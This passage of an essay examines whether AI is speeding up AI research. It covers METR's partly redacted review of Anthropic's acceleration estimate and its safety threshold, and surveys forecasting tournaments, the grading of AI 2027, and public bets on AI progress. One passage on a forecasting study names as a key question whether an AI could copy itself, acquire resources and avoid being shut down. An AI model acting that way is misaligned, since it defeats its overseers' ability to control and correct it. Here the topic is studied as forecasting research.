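A current rate of 29 points a year and an acceleration by a factor of 1.9 imply that Anthropic's earlier rate was about 15. That is close to the rate Epoch finds for the best models of all companies since 2024, which suggests that the baseline wasn't unusually slow, provided the two indices use roughly the same unit. If the baseline was slow and Anthropic's normal rate was 20, the acceleration is only a factor of 1.45.

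Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If so, Anthropic's pace should drop back once it has caught up. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic had tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he came away convinced.

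Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR could state its general conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which leaves researchers at both organisations uncertain.

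Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help competitors speed up too. That reason is plausible, but it would apply whether the hidden evidence was strong or weak. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

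In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and, despite the redactions, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

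The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

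Anthropic's stock-market filings moved in the same direction. The company first said only that it might soon meet the threshold. According to Rodriguez, it declared in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Tech Trenches, a newsletter very sceptical of the company, notes that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the filings deserve somewhat more trust than a blog post. But the benchmark data can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of two, which is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

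McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including its position on the threshold. To let outsiders check METR's result, the report would need to include each model's scores by training date, the benchmarks behind them and at least the growth rates of the main inputs.

### What staff think AI does for them

Anthropic's employees give a much higher figure than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Staff had reported about half that for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

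METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. Participants in the 2025 trial also misjudged their own speed. They believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 12 to about 8, which is still far above two. But nobody knows whether people misjudge large effects by the same factor as small ones.

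METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff opinion before, when the opinions supported the opposite conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. In May, METR replied that the survey was too small and poorly framed, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate it completely.

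METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on evidence that wasn't public. METR gave little weight to staff opinion, whether it suggested that AI was contributing little or a great deal.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, argues that something near the 12-fold figure could be right. Her estimate has three steps:

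1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 2² to 3² times as fast, or four to nine times.
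3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, perhaps tenfold.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour matters more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same calculation gives about three to five times. If it matters less, with an exponent of 0.3, the result is about 10 to 39 times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and its agreement with the polls could easily be a coincidence. Still, her argument shows that a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company.

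### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

If AI has doubled the pace of research, this could be a one-time gain or the start of a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Suppose each step up in capability makes the next one take three times as much research. If the better model lets a company do four times as much research a month, the next step takes three quarters as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If the better model only doubles the amount of research, the next step takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

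METR's finding fits either case, because METR has measured only one change of pace. It found no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and some evidence that a few growth rates had recently risen again. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its current view.

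Rodriguez describes what would happen if the acceleration kept building, with two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months. Cotra's estimate that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the same condition. Neither has shown that the condition holds. Naam estimated in September, before METR's report, that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That estimate would need updating, but a doubled pace is not enough to refute it.

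If Cotra is right that each improvement takes more work than the last, and if Anthropic hires no faster than before, even a constant pace from here would imply a growing contribution from AI. The pace would have to keep rising from one generation of models to the next, without faster growth in compute or staff, to show that the loop sustains itself.

Two delays at Anthropic will make its next results harder to interpret. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. At 29 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 3 points on AECI, so a slower rise in early 2027 might reflect the later start rather than a weaker loop. Tech Trenches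 objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders would have to take Anthropic's word for how large a correction to make.

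## Forecasts, bets and how they were resolved

People who disagree about whether AI research will keep speeding up can write down their predictions and have someone check them later. Forecasters do this by breaking the dispute into questions, each with a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding the answer.

In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027, METR or another public evaluation will show AI agents completing software tasks that take people at least eight hours, and succeeding at least half the time. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would satisfy that. Khoja also gives a 40% chance that an AI system will judge violations of chess's touch-move rule, which obliges a player who touches a piece to move it, about as reliably as a careful person. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations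 and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases.

### Scoring a believer and a doubter

Forecasters often score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

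Suppose the question is whether the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by more than 10 points in 2027. Someone who expects steady progress says 90%, and someone who doubts it says 30%.

| Outcome | Believer's score | Doubter's score |
|---|---|---|
| The index gains more than 10 points | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| It gains 10 points or less | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The score on a single question depends mostly on which side the forecaster was on, but over several questions overconfidence also worsens the average. If the two forecasters each repeat their answer on five such questions and three of the events happen, both average 0.33, which is worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

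Squaring the difference also rewards honesty. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

Predictions without probabilities are much harder to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is one of the few publications that grade their own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. A good forecaster making bold predictions could have the same 48% hit rate as a poor forecaster making easy ones.

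### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, started a contest on the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in time for the June 2022 deadline, nearly matching their forecast for three years later.

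They were also too low on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. The platform's limit on how much uncertainty a forecaster could express may explain part of that miss. In a comment under *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's first review, one participant guessed that without the limit, their range would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that removing it wouldn't have saved their MATH forecast.

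Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other people's. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had put a 41% chance on a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament, then superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on other topics), and finally Hypermind. The tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so he had to judge its participants against newer forecasts instead of results.

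Open Philanthropy reviewed one of Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments and found that the crowd narrowly beat chance and did worse than it usually does on the site. Most of the tournament's questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

By the end of 2024, forecasters had learned to expect fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's survey forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

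| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
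| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents came mostly from the audience of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Yet even they underestimated revenue by almost half. The only benchmark score they clearly overestimated was on SWE-bench Verified, where they forecast 88%. Epoch AI put that benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, so it doubted that faulty problems had held scores down. But if OpenAI's later audit is right, 88% may have been higher than any model could honestly score, and the miss isn't much evidence of slow progress.

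People who expected machines that can do everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey's questions as people who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree widely about how close AI with those scores would be to doing everything.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The panel's median forecast for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%, but a model had already reached 33% on an earlier set of problems. The sets may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't clearly show that the forecast was too low. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than it had expected nine months earlier.

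### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough dated, numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a multiplier, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure the group later revised to closer to 75%.

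Some of the individual predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure also depends on the graders' choice to average within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute, which the group considers less informative than what models can do. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's 2025 model. A chart published with the scenario contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace of the line on that chart.

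*AI 2027* had AI taking over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Dividing the time from publication to each date by the 0.65 multiplier moves the dates to late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group arrived at mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasters have moved their own dates in both directions. During 2025 they moved them later, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that the dates were getting closer to its own estimate of 2032. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

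Faster growth in time horizons was one reason for the change. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The correction may be sensible, but it changes the standard, not the measured pace of progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue.

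METR's report on Anthropic then changed their dates much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that if METR was right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace all human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. If we count it as having happened, his Brier score on that question is 0.92.

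The 65% figure from February and the November finding that reality was five months ahead of the scenario are compatible, because the first combined many measures and the second covers only how much AI speeds up progress. The November finding also depends on METR's central estimates, which imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress were only 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of what METR considered plausible, AI would be speeding it up by a factor of only about 1.2, and the scenario would probably be ahead of reality again. Naam still thinks the scenario is ahead on the length of real research tasks.

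### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 to bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by then:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot.
2. Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
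4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn proofs from mathematical papers into code that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. Each has promised to donate his own stake to charity whoever wins, so the outcome only decides who picks the charities.

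The two men tried to prevent arguments about the result. A panel of judges has broad discretion and can take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has actually done it. After a mathematician raised concerns about task 10, they limited it to proofs that build on mathematics already available in a computer-checkable form, and suggested requiring success on 20 papers out of 20.

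The bet is unresolved, and Marcus still looks more likely to win. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance. AI has since advanced a great deal in mathematics, and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes task 10 look within reach. But in late November 2026, Mowshowitz was still calling AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Brundage wins only if AI fails at no more than two tasks. If it can't write the books or the screenplays, it has to do everything else, including making a Nobel-calibre discovery with hardly any human help.

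A win for Brundage would be much more informative than a win for Marcus. The two agreed that eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but AI progress could double in speed and AI might still be unable to write a great screenplay. One reader commented at the time that tasks 7 to 9 demanded more than he expected of AGI. The threshold also matters a great deal. The same Metaculus page lists a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

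### Offers to Musk and bets on the forums

Marcus has also tried to bet against Elon Musk. After Musk tweeted a prediction about AGI, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too, and his *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes how an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

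Musk accepted neither offer, and when his date passed, even the best models were reliable only on short software tasks. His not betting is weak evidence of what he believed, since even $10 million would hardly matter to him.

Smaller offers are common on the Effective Altruism Forum. One regular commenter proposes bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines, including one under *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an article from the Obsolete newsletter. Its author had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, but by January 2025 had concluded that the prediction was wrong.

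In another bet on the forum, described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt gives himself about a 25% chance of winning and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) gives him about 4%. Both expect to profit at any odds between those two estimates. For example, if Remmelt stakes $100 to win $900, he expects to gain $150 on average, and Marcus expects to gain $60.

Yet this bet can't do much to settle how fast AI is progressing. Under the terms Remmelt and Marcus set, one sign of a crash is annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, which was already earning at more than twice that rate at the end of 2024. Remmelt put the chance of no crash at 75% and Marcus put it at 96%, so if there is no crash, the odds shift towards Marcus's view by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.96 ÷ 0.75). They also agree that AI will develop more gradually than in *AI 2027*.

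Someone can expect to lose a bet and still keep most of their view. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed tasks ranging from scoring above 80% on MMLU to unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. After Minerva's jump on MATH, one of the people offering the bet cut his chance of winning to 50% by 2026 and 25% by 2030, but his median date for AGI moved by only a few years. He had looked at the problems himself for the first time and decided that MATH was easier than its reputation suggested. Bets discourage people from making claims they don't believe, but the loser can always conclude that the test was a bad one.

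### Criteria that hold back a date

Metaculus also asks when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. The crowd's median date has moved later even as models have mastered one benchmark after another, which looks like evidence that people expect a slowdown. The criteria suggest a different explanation. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
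- score at least 90% on a demanding test of common sense in reading
- beat 75% of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Today's models would answer the SAT questions easily, but they are trained on so much of the web that they have almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could reject a model with a perfect score. The Loebner Prize stopped running years ago, and AI companies have little reason to show that their best model can play a game from 1984. The forecast date can move later because nobody is trying to meet one of the conditions.

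Combining conditions also lowers the odds quickly. If each of four independent conditions has an 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance of all four is only 41%. Asking forecasters for a separate date for each condition would show which one is making the combined date later. If it's the Atari game, a later combined date is hardly evidence of a slowdown.

Vague wording can cause the opposite problem and let a result count when it shouldn't. In 2023, a reader told Steinhardt that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, and saw nothing in the text of the Metaculus question to exclude it. Someone replied that a comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, because a model with a calculator could solve some problems by trying 1,000 possible answers. The rule makes sense, but it should have been in the question's text.

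### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand which observations would change their minds, which makes the result harder for either side to dismiss. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this with AI risk. The 22 participants were either AI experts who were very worried about AI or sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters.

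After long discussions, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

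The groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and no observation before 2030 could do much to settle that.

The method should work better for disputes about the near future. Naam and the AI Futures Project would be good candidates, since they have very different expectations of how well AI will do on real research tasks in 2027, and OpenAI already collects the data. They would still have to agree on which tasks to include and what counts as an AI doing one without help.

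### Whether insiders know better

In December 2024, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that outsiders shouldn't defer to people in the AI industry. They thought insiders were little better informed than everyone else and had "an incentive to say things that are in their commercial interests".

The first half of that argument has not held up well. Even in 2022, one participant in two of the forecasting contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. By late 2026, the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew was much larger. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration properly only with unreleased models, and the result surprised some of the best-informed outsiders. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only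 1.15 to 1.3 this year. thezvi adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying publicly for some time that progress was this fast.

The warning about incentives still holds. Musk runs an AI company, and his date for superhuman AI was wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, published a widely read set of forecasts in 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him wrong for predicting that open models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead, since Chinese models are only about three to six months behind. His forecast of AGI by 2027 is still unresolved.

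Insiders' extra knowledge doesn't help outsiders who can't check what insiders tell them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report was "missing too much". Cotra, who found the trend alarming, also wanted far more concrete evidence. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access much like that of its employees, but it can decide how long the access lasts.

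Outsiders can ask insiders for probabilities and dates. In 2022, Steinhardt had the impression that AI experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. A year later, the AI experts in a forecasting tournament had done better than the superforecasters. He thought effort might explain part of the gap between his impression and this result, because his impression came from casual hallway conversations, while the tournament asked for numbers and paid a little for accuracy.
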